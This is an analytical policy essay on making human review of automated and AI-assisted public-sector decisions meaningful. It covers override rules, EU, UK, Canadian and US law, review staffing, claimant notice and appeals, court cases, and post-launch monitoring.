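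### Who may override, and what it costs them

The official who reads the file should be able to change the result. Australia's disability insurance law reserves that power for a chief executive, and the country's aged care assessors lost it altogether. Requiring a supervisor's approval is a milder restriction, and it makes sense in child protection, where an override can leave a child in danger. In a benefits agency, the danger lies in stopping payments, so doing that should require a second official's approval, whether or not the first official agrees with the software.

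Paperwork can make the formal power to override a flag useless. Suppose the agency expects an official to review 16 files in an eight-hour day, or 30 minutes each. Accepting a flag takes one click, while overriding it requires a form that takes another 15 minutes. Three quarters of the flags are wrong, so an official who judged every file correctly would override 12 of the 16 and need three extra hours. She would finish fewer than 12 files a day and miss her target, while a colleague who accepted every flag would meet it.

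The agency can remove the extra paperwork for disagreeing by asking for the same record whether an official accepts or overrides the system's output, such as a sentence naming the evidence that decided the case. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive*, the 2024 draft of Canada's amendments, would require departments to document overrides and use them to find faults in the system. This is worth doing, but if officials have to document only overrides, agreeing with the system will still take less work.

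Performance targets can have the same effect. Officials judged on how much money they recover have a reason to agree with the software, while a quota of overrides encourages them to disagree just to meet it. A fairer measure is to have two other officials decide a sample of the files without seeing the first result, then compare the decisions. Managers should also not treat an official who reasonably overrode a correct flag more harshly than one who accepted a wrong flag.

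*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), from the UK's Government Communications, gives the example of an imaginary hiring manager called Sarah. Her employer requires her to check an AI tool's scores for job applicants but makes the training optional. She changes none of the scores because each comes with a plausible rationale, and she assumes that her employer would not have supplied an unreliable tool. Sarah has the authority to disagree but no information about how often the tool is wrong.

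### What the law requires of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which incorporates amendments up to July 2026, lists five things that a reviewer must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
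- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

The supplier must first deliver a system that makes these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate". Another article requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The second ability is the weakest protection, because automation bias persisted in experiments even after people received training about it.

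Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face picked out of camera footage, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have especially serious consequences. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, gives practical advice on all these duties until common European standards are available.

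The 2023 directive of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires a human to make the final decision at impact levels III and IV, and also requires "specific human intervention points" during the decision-making process. The 2024 draft describes these interventions more clearly. Officials review the system's decisions or recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness" and can override them. They also receive recurring training on how the system works. At levels I and II, the system may decide alone, although people take part in quality assurance and can override it.

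Vought's memorandum M-25-21 requires US agencies to periodically train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI on the particular system they use. Human oversight must be "suitable", and agencies must provide a fail-safe against significant harm "when practicable" and consistent with their existing practices. The memorandum's example of when a human check is impracticable is a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Suspending a benefit is rarely that urgent. A benefits agency could meet the fail-safe duty simply by continuing payments whenever the software fails or the reviewer hasn't finished.

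The ICO, the UK regulator, gives the most specific guidance in its draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For human involvement to be meaningful, reviewers should assess the decision while they can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. They should do this for every person, so occasional spot checks do not count. Having designed the system does not count either. The agency should record how the human was involved.

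The review must also come before the decision takes effect. If the benefits agency's software suspends payments and an official investigates over the next two months, the suspension itself is probably an automated decision. The ICO gives freezing a bank account for suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant.

| Rule | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | To disregard, override, reverse or stop | The system's capacities and limits, and how to read its output | No requirement |
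| Canada, levels III and IV (2024 draft) | To make the final decision and override | Recurring technical training | No requirement |
| US M-25-21 | Whatever oversight is "suitable" | Periodic training on the particular system | No requirement |
| ICO draft guidance | To alter the decision | The system's logic, limits and risks, and the relevant data | Before the decision takes effect, with no minimum |

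None of these rules specifies how long a review should take. The nearest substitute is a test that the ICO proposed in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement alone proves little, because reviewers should usually agree with an accurate system. But only a quarter of the benefits agency's flags are right, so if officials accepted 95% of them, the agency would struggle to show that the officials had genuinely assessed them.

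Regulators have begun to enforce the requirement for human review of automated decisions, though the largest case so far is in the private sector. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automatically suspending and removing drivers without adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal. In Britain, ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

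### The duty to find out whether a system is reliable

The UK's specific safeguards do not cover decisions that receive meaningful review, but Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of public law still applies. Under this rule, public authorities must take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision. He thinks this includes information about the suitability and reliability of any AI system that materially influences the decision, as well as the facts of the case.

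The rule comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. It then had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council was acting unreasonably and directed it to carry out the original plan. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but lacked the information he needed, because he had not established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

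An official who stops a benefit because of a flag may be in a similar position. She knows that the software has flagged the claimant, but perhaps not that three quarters of flagged claimants are innocent. Under Huq's approach, the authority would have to learn more about the system if officials relied on it heavily than if they used it only to decide which file to open next.

The duty has firm limits. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to ask and how far to pursue it. A decision is not unlawful merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. Under the *Wednesbury* standard, the traditional English test of irrationality, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the necessary information. The missing information must be so central that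 deciding without it was irrational. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that having the relevant information matters more when the authority has wider discretion.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He argues for a more demanding duty to inquire and suggests, as an alternative, that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because when officials rely heavily on a system, its reliability can become central to a rational decision.

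A court could take Huq's route without inventing a new test. But an agency that had commissioned one mediocre study of its system could say that it had inquired, and *Plantagenet Alliance* would make that answer hard to defeat. Craig's approach would give claimants a better chance in such a case, but judges would have to assess technical evidence in more detail. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, said in a lecture that the methods of judicial review are in some ways not yet suited to scrutinising AI.

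An agency can satisfy either view without asking every caseworker to test the software. The duty to investigate belongs to the agency, which can do so once and give officials a page of results. For the benefits agency, the page would state that about one flag in four is correct and name any group for which the share is lower. It would also list the records the screen uses, how old they are, and what information the screen lacks, such as a recent hospital stay.

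### How many officials a real review needs

Reviewing 6,500 flags at 30 minutes each takes 3,250 hours a year, the work of about two full-time officials. At five minutes each, it takes about 540 hours, or a third of one official's time. These figures don't show how many innocent people each review clears, so a manager comparing only the hours would be tempted to choose the shorter review.

If reviewers catch 30% of the 4,900 wrong flags, they clear 1,470 people and leave 3,430 wrongly flagged. Even if they never clear a fraudster, 68% of the people still flagged are innocent. Reviewers would have to catch more than two thirds of the wrong flags for most of the remaining people to be guilty.

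The table also includes a better review, in which officials use their half hour to check payroll records and telephone the claimant. Its 80% catch rate is an assumption, used for comparison.

| Review | Hours a year | Innocent people cleared | Innocent people still flagged | Money wrongly withheld for two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, catching 30% | 540 | 1,470 | 3,430 | £5.5 million |
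| 30 minutes, catching 30% | 3,250 | 1,470 | 3,430 | £5.5 million |
| 30 minutes, catching 80% | 3,250 | 3,920 | 980 | £1.6 million |

The middle row shows that when officials spend longer on the same incomplete file, the agency pays for two officials and the claimants gain nothing. Extra time helps only if officials have something to check and permission to contact people.

If the better review worked as assumed, the extra 2,710 hours would cost about £81,000 at £30 an hour and would spare 2,450 households the loss of £1,600 each, or £3.9 million in all. The agency would not see most of that benefit in its own budget, because it repays the money eventually either way, so a business case that counts only departmental costs tends to favour the five-minute review.

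An agency can estimate its catch rate before launch by adding 100 old files to the review queue, all from claimants who later proved innocent. Each file would contain only what officials would have known at the time. If reviewers clear 30, the true rate is probably between 20% and 40%. That range is precise enough to tell a poor review from a good one, and the test would provide the evidence Green wants from agencies before they rely on a reviewer.

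If the agency can afford only one official, it should raise the score at which the screen flags people until about 3,250 files a year remain. The agency will miss some fraud, but each flagged person will get a proper review. Keeping all 6,500 flags and halving the time for each would be worse. Reviewing only half of the flags would not work either, because under the ICO's draft the unreviewed suspensions would be automated decisions.

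The agency could also admit that it is automating the decision, and provide the notice and rights of challenge that the law then requires. That may be better for claimants than a five-minute review that catches few errors and removes those safeguards. But three quarters of this screen's flags are wrong, which makes it too inaccurate to stop anyone's payments without a real human review. If nobody will pay for that review, the agency should use the flags only to prompt a letter asking the claimant to confirm some details, and should continue payments in the meantime.

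### Reviewing AI that drafts decisions

Language models can now summarise a case file, recommend a decision and write the letter explaining it. This makes the reviewer's job harder to define, because the draft already looks finished. An official can spend ten minutes improving the wording without considering whether the claim should have succeeded.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes such tools as potentially ideal for producing recommendations that overworked officials can rubber-stamp. It raises the possibility that thinking is a duty an official cannot delegate. It cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who has defended some rubber-stamping as a way to get acceptable decisions at a tolerable cost. That defence has some force for renewals and other routine approvals, but it is weak for refusals, where the stated reasons are supposed to be the ones that led the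 official to refuse. If the software wrote those reasons and the official only signed them, they may not have been anyone's actual reasons for refusing.

The agency can avoid this by having the official first record the result and the two or three facts that decided it. The software then drafts a letter from those notes. The official checks the letter against the notes, which is much easier than checking an argument they did not write against a whole file.

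Summaries are riskier, because the most damaging mistake can be an omission. If a summary of an asylum interview leaves out a threat against the applicant's sister, the official can't discover this by reading the summary. Officials can use links to the transcript to catch invented statements, but not missing ones. They have to read the original for the facts on which a case depends. If the transcript takes 40 minutes to read and the summary five, an agency that counts on saving 35 minutes per case is assuming that officials won't read the transcript. The tool can still save time as an index for finding passages again.

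The UK's Home Office faces criticism over two AI asylum tools, one that summarises interviews and one that searches country information. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) finds inadequate safeguards against inaccurate information entering decisions, and no adequate assessment of how the tools affect their quality. The group has since published a report alleging errors in the tools and called for their suspension, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. These findings come from a group that campaigns against such uses of AI. The Home Office could measure whether the summaries change decisions by having officials decide the same cases with and without them.

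### Reviewing agents that act in many steps

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, most of which it chooses itself. An agent that investigates flagged claims for the benefits agency might search payroll records under a misspelled name and find a second job that belongs to someone else. It might then write to the claimant at an old address, wait two weeks, record that she failed to respond and draft a suspension. The official reviewing the draft would see an undeclared job and an unanswered letter, which would seem to support each other even though both resulted from mistakes the agent made at least two weeks earlier.

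Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent takes ten steps per case and gets each right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, about 9.6% of cases would contain at least one mistake, or roughly 620 out of 6,500. Some of those mistakes would be harmless, but a reviewer who saw only the final draft couldn't easily tell which.

Regulators are still working out what they expect of organisations that use AI agents. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on how organisations control them. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, lists security, logging and legal responsibility for personal data among the themes of the request, and says that the answers will inform the statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the regulator's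 director of technology regulation has already said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". Canada's directive already covers such agents, because the Government of Canada applies it to a system that makes even one decision in a series leading to the final one.

Since no single moment is suitable for review, the agency has to create several. These should come just before steps that can hurt the claimant or are hard to undo. The benefits agent could search records and compare figures freely, but it would have to stop for an official before attributing a job to a claimant, sending a letter with a deadline, recording a failure to respond, or changing a payment. At each stop, the official should see the source record and be able to correct it. The agent must then redo every later step that relied on the mistake, because otherwise the false job would be removed from the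 file while the missed deadline remained.

If each of the 6,500 cases had four of these stops, at ten minutes each, officials would need about 4,300 hours, more than they would need for a single half-hour review of each case. An agency can reduce that time by letting the agent drop a case without approval as soon as the records show that nothing is wrong. It should also limit the number of cases the agent can open in a day to the number its officials can review. If the agent opened all 6,500 overnight, two officials would have more than a year's work waiting, and their manager would have a strong reason to rush them.

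## Giving affected people notice, reasons and a way to contest

Even a careful reviewer will miss some errors. Suppose Ruth Hale, a cleaner, receives £800 a month from the benefits agency with the fraud screen. She earns £1,180 a month, and the income limit is £1,500. When she renews her claim in June, software matches her to a payroll record showing another £640 from a catering company. The record belongs to a different R. Hale who lives nearby. An official reads the file, sees an income of £1,820 and refuses the renewal. Hale knows she has never worked for a caterer, but she can correct the mistake only if the agency tells her about the record and listens to her answer.

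### From the claim form to the corrected record

The agency should give the first notice on the claim form, explaining that it compares claims with payroll records and that software selects some claims for checking. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive requires a plain-language notice of this kind before the decision, through every channel the service uses, so a notice on a website would not be enough for people who claim by post. Most people will skim past a general notice, though, so when the software finds the catering job, the agency should send Hale a specific one before making a decision. A ten-minute phone call at that stage would probably end the case.

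If the agency refuses her anyway, the letter should name a person she can contact who can see the file, because call centre staff who see only the word "refused" can't help her.

She also needs the agency to correct both the June decision and the error that led to it, which was linking someone else's earnings to her. European and UK data protection law lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected, and normally requires the organisation to tell anyone it has shared the data with about the correction. If an official corrects only the decision, the software may make the same false match in July. The agency therefore has to remove the link and check that the correction survives the next data delivery.

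The reviewer should have the power to change the result and should not be the official who refused the claim. Draft guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), advises organisations to give reviewers the original facts as well as the system's data, and to have them consider any new evidence from the person affected. The guidance does not accept spot checks as a substitute for this review, because the person affected must be able to start it.

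The ICO's draft gives the agency a month to act on a request, and two more if the case is complex. If payments stop in the meantime, Hale could lose between £800 and £2,400. American Medicaid rules address this problem by requiring a state to continue someone's services if they ask for a hearing before a cut takes effect. The state must normally give at least ten days' notice of the cut. If the person loses, the state may recover the cost of the continued services, which can frighten people with good cases out of appealing.

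Continuing payments during a review costs less than it may appear to. Suppose 1,000 claimants who each receive £800 a month ask for a review that takes two months, and 700 of them win. If the agency keeps paying everyone in the meantime, the winners receive £1.12 million without delay, which the agency would have owed them anyway. The extra cost is the £480,000 paid to the 300 who lose, some of which the agency can recover.

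### The same refusal explained twice

Here is a bad explanation of Hale's refusal:

> We have completed a review of your claim using information from a range of sources, including advanced data analytics. Unfortunately, you do not meet the eligibility criteria. If you are unhappy with this outcome, please visit our website.

Every sentence in it is true, but Hale can't tell whether the problem is her income, her address or a missing form. The agency could have written this instead:

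> We have refused to renew your allowance from 1 July because our records show that your income in May was above the limit of £1,500 (regulation 14). You told us that you earned £1,180 from Brightway Cleaning. Payroll records we received on 9 June also show £640 from Northgate Catering, which brings the total to £1,820. A computer program linked the Northgate record to you by surname, first initial and postcode. I checked the total and made the decision. If the Northgate job is not yours, your income was £1,180 and you qualify. You have until 15 July to tell us by phone, by post or online, and we will check the record with the employer. You do not need to send proof first. An official who has not worked on your case will review it and can change the decision. We will keep paying you £800 a month until then. My name is Daniel Reeve. You can call me on the number above, and I can see your file.

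Hale can contest the second letter because it includes a claim she can deny, that she earned £640 from Northgate. It also gives her the rule, so an adviser could argue that the agency misread regulation 14 even if the earnings were hers. She can see from the sentence about what would change the result that only the catering job is worth disputing. The agency also describes how the program linked the records, which reveals a weak method that may have affected other people too.

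The promise to check with the employer matters as much as the reasons. Without it, Hale would have to prove that she never had a job, much as Robodebt's recipients had to disprove their debts.

The letter gives detailed reasons without revealing what score triggers a check or which other signs the screen uses, and anyone who read the claim form already knew about the payroll records. This addresses a worry agencies sometimes have, that detailed reasons will teach people to cheat. An agency should not refuse a claim for a purely statistical reason, such as Hale's resemblance to people who committed fraud in the past, because no explanation would let the claimant contest it.

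### What each set of rules would give her

Article 22C, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) added to the UK GDPR, gives Hale rights only if Reeve's part in the decision was not meaningful. She could then respond, obtain human intervention, contest the result and receive information about the decision. The ICO's draft interprets the duty to inform broadly, as requiring an account of the factors in the person's own case and instructions on how to challenge the decision, so repeating a privacy notice would not be enough.

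If Reeve really did consider the file, Hale must rely on general public law and her ordinary right of appeal, even though his mistake hurts her as much as the computer's would have. The campaigning charity Public Law Project also criticised the change, arguing in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that most people would lose their existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, and that Parliament risked missing a chance to improve the safeguards.

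A separate UK rule covers data that authorities process for law enforcement, which can include a criminal fraud investigation. An authority can withhold the safeguards for listed reasons, such as protecting the investigation, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. A claimant might therefore get a human review without knowing about it or being able to contribute.

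The EU's GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. It also gives them the right to human intervention and to contest the decision if the automation is based on a contract or their consent. When a law authorizes the automation instead, as is usual for benefits, that law sets the safeguards, so a claimant in Vienna may find her rights of review in Austrian benefits law.

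The AI Act's right to explanation partly fills the gap for AI-assisted decisions. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people who believe a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used a listed high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation comes first. Hale could use Article 86 even if Reeve decided the case himself, provided the matching software counted as AI, but it would not give her a review. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must at least enable people to challenge the result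 effectively.

The date from which people can use Article 86 is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) dates the requirements for listed high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, following the July amendments. But Article 86 is in a different chapter, and most of the Act has applied since August 2026, so a claimant who invokes the right before December 2027 will probably face a dispute over whether it applies yet.

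In the United States, Vought requires agencies to ensure that people affected by AI-enabled decisions have "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". Agencies may adapt an existing appeals process and should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on people. The memorandum does not define "appropriate". An agency that formally waives a minimum practice must publish a summary, but an agency that decides review is not appropriate for a class of cases could argue that it is complying and has nothing to publish.

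| Rule | Notice that a system is used | Reasons for the individual decision | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Yes, if solely automated | Yes, if solely automated | Yes, if solely automated |
| EU GDPR | Yes, if solely automated | On request, if solely automated | Yes, but the law that permits automation may set the details |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | On request | On request: the system's role and the decision's main elements | No |
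| Canada's directive | Before the decision, from level II | With each refusal, from level II | No new right; departments must tell people about existing ones |
| US M-25-21 | No | No | "When appropriate" |

Canada's rules would help Hale most with notice and reasons, because they cover AI-assisted decisions and wouldn't require her to ask for either. But they require no notice for a level I system, and departments set the level by scoring their own systems. None of the five rules requires an agency to continue payments during a review, so claimants depend on the law governing the particular benefit.

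### What the courts have settled

Two European cases established who must explain a score and what the explanation must contain. In one, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman refused a bank loan because of her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court rejected this because a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It also saw a gap in protection if only the bank had made a decision, because the woman would have had to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The same gap would arise in government if a central fraud unit calculated scores and local offices signed the refusals.

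In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check, and she asked how the check worked. The CJEU held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this requirement, because few people could understand it. The organisation may meet it by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, as the good letter does by stating that Hale would qualify without the Northgate earnings.

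The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen points out that this made an Austrian restriction on access to trade secrets unlawful. But the judgment only covers decisions that are solely automated, so an agency with a genuine human reviewer can still argue that it owes no such explanation.

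Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell sharply. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court ordered the state to restore the earlier budgets until it gave proper notice of its reasons, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2015. Once the claimants' experts could examine the formula, they found serious faults. According to Richard Eppink, one of the claimants' lawyers, the state had discarded about two thirds of its records as unreliable and built the formula from the rest. In 2016 the lower court held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process.

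The Idaho case established that explaining a number isn't enough if the method behind it is unsound. It also shows why people need access to that method, because an individual could have disputed her own assessment for years without discovering the missing records.

Houston's school district used a private company's model to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. The company kept the software secret, even from the district. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district would not correct an individual mistake promptly because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge found that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores and let their procedural claim go to trial. He rejected their claim that the model was too irrational to use.

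The district settled before trial, agreeing not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable. The ruling was therefore not a final judgment, and other courts do not have to follow it. Its reasoning is still useful to agencies because the judge did not require the company to publish its secrets. He suggested that the remedy might instead be for the district to stop basing dismissals on a secret method.

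### What became of the American opt-out

Affected people could also avoid some disputes by choosing to deal with a human from the start. The Biden White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems "in favor of a human alternative, where appropriate". Its chapter on this principle, *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, also called for timely human help when a system fails.

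OMB's 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, turned the proposal into a duty with wide exceptions. Agencies had to give people a convenient way to opt out of AI in favor of a human alternative where practicable. The duty did not cover AI used solely to detect fraud, because people committing fraud would opt out to avoid detection. A Chief AI Officer could also waive the duty if the human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency.

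In March 2025, while the new administration was revising the policy, the ACLU (2025), an American civil liberties group, led a coalition asking OMB to keep the memorandum's transparency provisions, including notice to people harmed by AI. A month later, OMB dropped the notice and the general opt-out in M-25-21, leaving only a qualified opt-out in pilots.

This was a smaller loss for someone like Hale than it may seem, because the 2024 exception for fraud detection would probably have covered her case, and she had no reason to opt out before the software made its mistake. A human alternative can also be slower or less fair than the system, as it might be for asylum seekers before the strictest Miami judges. An opt-out is most useful when a person knows in advance that a system won't work for them. For example, someone with a speech impairment may know that an automated phone line can't recognize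 their speech, and a right to appeal its eventual decision comes too late.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Public statistics on appeals rarely separate decisions made with software from the rest, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but they do show how seldom people appeal. In Medicare Advantage, for example, private insurers provide public health insurance to older and disabled Americans. These insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, according to the health research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, leaving about 2.8 million unchallenged. Insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals, or about 306,000.

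Britain's Personal Independence Payment helps disabled people with extra costs. In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions reported that since 2013 claimants had appealed about 10% of its decisions, and tribunals had overturned about 5% of all decisions. At that time claimants were winning around three quarters of the appeals that tribunals heard. Both figures can be true because many appeals never reached a hearing, for example because the claimant withdrew or the department changed its decision first.

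People who don't appeal are harder to study than those who do. In *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), Cowan and Halliday interviewed people who had not asked for a review after an English council refused them help with homelessness. Some did not know they could. Others expected the council to defend its own decision, or were too worn out to continue. None of these reasons depends on whether the council was right, so the lack of an appeal is poor evidence that someone accepts a decision.

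Suppose the benefits agency refuses 10,000 claims, 500 people appeal and 400 of them win. If the unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as the challenged ones, another 7,600 people would be missing money they are owed. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and advisers encourage them to. Some people also win because they bring new evidence, so the first official may have decided correctly on the evidence available. The 80% success rate is a good reason to suspect errors among the other 9,500 refusals, but it can't show how many there are. The low number of appeals also doesn't show that the agency was right in 96% of cases, although officials sometimes imply this by dividing the appeals the agency lost by all its decisions.

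The agency can estimate how many unchallenged refusals were wrong by having officials contact a random sample of the claimants and decide their cases again. If 30 out of 200 were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 10% and 20%, or between 950 and 1,900 people. The ICO's draft recommends monitoring the results of reviews because frequent changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. This is useful, but it covers only people who asked for a review.

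### Who should do the work of correcting errors

Critics object that individual appeals make the people harmed by a system responsible for repairing it. Hale may spend days on the phone correcting a link to the wrong job that the software made in a fraction of a second. This is hardest for people who are ill, don't speak the language well or have just lost their income. In the agency's better staffing plan, careful officials still left 980 innocent people flagged. If one in ten of them appealed and every appeal succeeded, 882 would still be flagged.

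An agency can address part of this by reviewing adverse decisions without waiting for a request. Under the same plan, at most 2,580 people, including the fraudsters, would still be flagged. Having a second official spend half an hour on each case would cost about £39,000 a year. If this caught half of the remaining mistakes, 490 households would avoid losing £1,600 each. But a second official who read only Hale's file would see the same £640 from Northgate, so the review has to include contact with the claimant.

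A successful appeal should also trigger an automatic review of similar cases. Once Hale shows that the program matched her by initial and postcode, the agency can search for everyone else matched that way. This is probably the correction that takes the least work, because one complaint can lead the agency to hundreds of cases. Robodebt's managers instead kept pursuing similar debts after they lost at the tribunal.

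Collective complaints can force an agency to make this search. The Idaho claimants sued as a group representing about 4,000 people, and the Houston teachers had their union. A group can pay for experts whom no individual could afford, and can challenge the method as well as a single result. Under the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit body to complain for them, and EU countries may let such bodies complain without anyone's authorisation. The UK has not adopted the second option for data protection complaints, so a charity that discovers a faulty system there still needs an affected person to come forward. Group litigation is slow. The Idaho case took more than four years to reach its main ruling, although the early order protected people's budgets in the meantime.

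Representation helps those who do appeal. In a 1989 study of British tribunals, Genn and Genn estimated that having a representative raised the chance of winning a social security appeal from 30% to 48%, after allowing for differences between cases. Tribunals have changed a lot since then, but people still need help. The Idaho court was also concerned about participants who had no suitable person to help them appeal. An agency that funds independent advice pays for more challenges to its own decisions, so the money should come from a budget that its managers can't cut when the agency starts losing appeals.

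Chatbots now offer cheaper help. One could draft Hale's reply from the second letter in a minute, but from the first it could produce little more than a longer complaint with nothing specific in it. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. More appeals are welcome if they uncover mistakes that people used to leave unchallenged, but they also lengthen the queue. An agency that makes appealing easier therefore also needs more reviewers and a stronger commitment to paying people while they wait.

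## Monitoring a system in use and stopping it

Most people never appeal, so an agency has to look for errors itself to learn how a system treats people. Pre-launch tests soon go out of date because suppliers update their software, payroll companies change their file formats, and a factory closure brings a new kind of claimant to the benefits office. Vought requires agencies to design their monitoring of high-impact AI to detect such changes, but lets them choose what to count.

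### Reading the numbers

Most of the useful figures are already in an agency's case records. They are hard to interpret because a drop in almost any of them can have a good or a bad cause.

| Measure | Good reason for a fall | Bad reason for a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | The system makes fewer mistakes | Officials have stopped checking |
| Reversals on appeal | Officials make fewer wrong decisions | People with strong cases give up |
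| Complaints | Fewer things go wrong | The agency closed its phone line |
| Gap in error rates between groups | The worse-treated group does better | The better-treated group does worse |
| Time per review | Officials know the work better | Officials read the score and skip the file |
| Refused people who reapply and succeed | First decisions are better | People refused once don't come back |

The last measure matters because agencies quickly lose track of the people they turn down. If a claimant is refused in June and approved in August with the same income and household, the June decision was probably wrong. The agency can also check whether refused claimants later appear in its homelessness or emergency payment records.

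Officials who use a fraud screen also need to check some of the people it did not flag. If they open only flagged files, they find fraud only among the kinds of people the screen already flags. If the supplier then retrains the model on those results, the model becomes more likely to flag the same kinds of people. Opening a few hundred unflagged files a year, chosen at random, gives the supplier better training data.

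The override rate is easy to misread because it doesn't show what share of the software's mistakes officials catch. Suppose the hypothetical housing agency's software makes 1,000 recommendations a month and officials override five, all correctly. The software may have made six mistakes that month, or it may have made 100. To estimate the share officials catch, the agency can slip 40 test files with known errors into the queue and count how many are corrected.

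| | Attentive officials | Inattentive officials |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 40 | 34 (85%) | 2 (5%) |
| Real errors caught | 5 | 5 |
| Real errors, estimated | 5 ÷ 0.85 = about 6 | 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 |
| Real errors missed, estimated | 1 | 95 |

The estimate for the inattentive officials is rough. With two catches out of 40, the true catch rate could range from under 1% to about 17%, so the software might have made 30 mistakes or several hundred. Even if it made only 30, officials missed most of them. The method also assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so the agency should copy them from mistakes it has already found.

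Airports test their security staff in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Officials should know that tests take place but not which files are tests, and the agency must ensure that no test file can change a real person's payment. If managers use the results to discipline officials, the officials will start overriding anything that looks odd.

### What a clean sample proves

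Planted files test the officials. To test the decisions themselves, an agency has to take a random sample and decide the cases again.

Suppose the benefits agency picks 300 of a year's 100,000 decisions at random, has experienced officials redo them from scratch, and finds no serious error. At the usual 95% confidence, this result rules out only error rates above about 1%, so as many as 1,000 people could have received a seriously wrong decision. If 1% of all decisions were seriously wrong, each sampled decision would still have a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 300 were sound would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

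Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which the highest plausible error rate after a sample with no errors is three divided by the sample size. An error-free sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to 0.1%, or 100 people in 100,000, but would take ten times as much work as a sample of 300. It takes less work to sample only the decisions where errors do harm, in this case refusals. If the agency refuses 5,000 claims a year and a random sample of 300 refusals contains no errors, probably at most about 50 people were wrongly refused.

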